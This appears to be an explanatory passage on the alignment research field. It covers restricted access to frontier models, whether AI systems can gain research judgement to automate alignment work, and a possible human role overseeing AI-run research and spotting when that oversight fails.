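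Access to models and computing power might partly replace researchers' training in holding the field together. Resolution's founders expect that AI companies may share their strongest models only with organizations that have invested in security, which favours large organizations over small ones. The founders hope to share their research tools with others, but don't know whether the security rules will allow it. If companies do restrict access this way, they would influence who can do alignment research at all, as well as paying for some of it.

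How much of alignment research can be automated depends largely on whether AI systems acquire good research judgement. Resolution's founders wrote that AI systems could already do high-level mathematics and run experiments, but were worse than the best people at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. OpenAI's models have since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but people had chosen that problem long before. The founders also warn that mistakes in research that relies on judgement can be very hard to catch. If people still learn this judgement through years of mentoring, an organization that hires only experienced researchers relies on others to train new ones. The field may no longer need new human researchers, however, if AI systems acquire the same judgement.

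Automation could also create a new human role. AAAI's alignment track now invites papers on how to oversee AI systems that do research, including safety research, and how to recognize when that oversight is failing. The role would combine a supervisor's sense of which results to doubt with an auditor's methods for checking work too extensive to read in full. It would count as role hybridization if organizations hired people for it and those people trained others. The role would last only as long as people remained better than AI systems at finding the mistakes.
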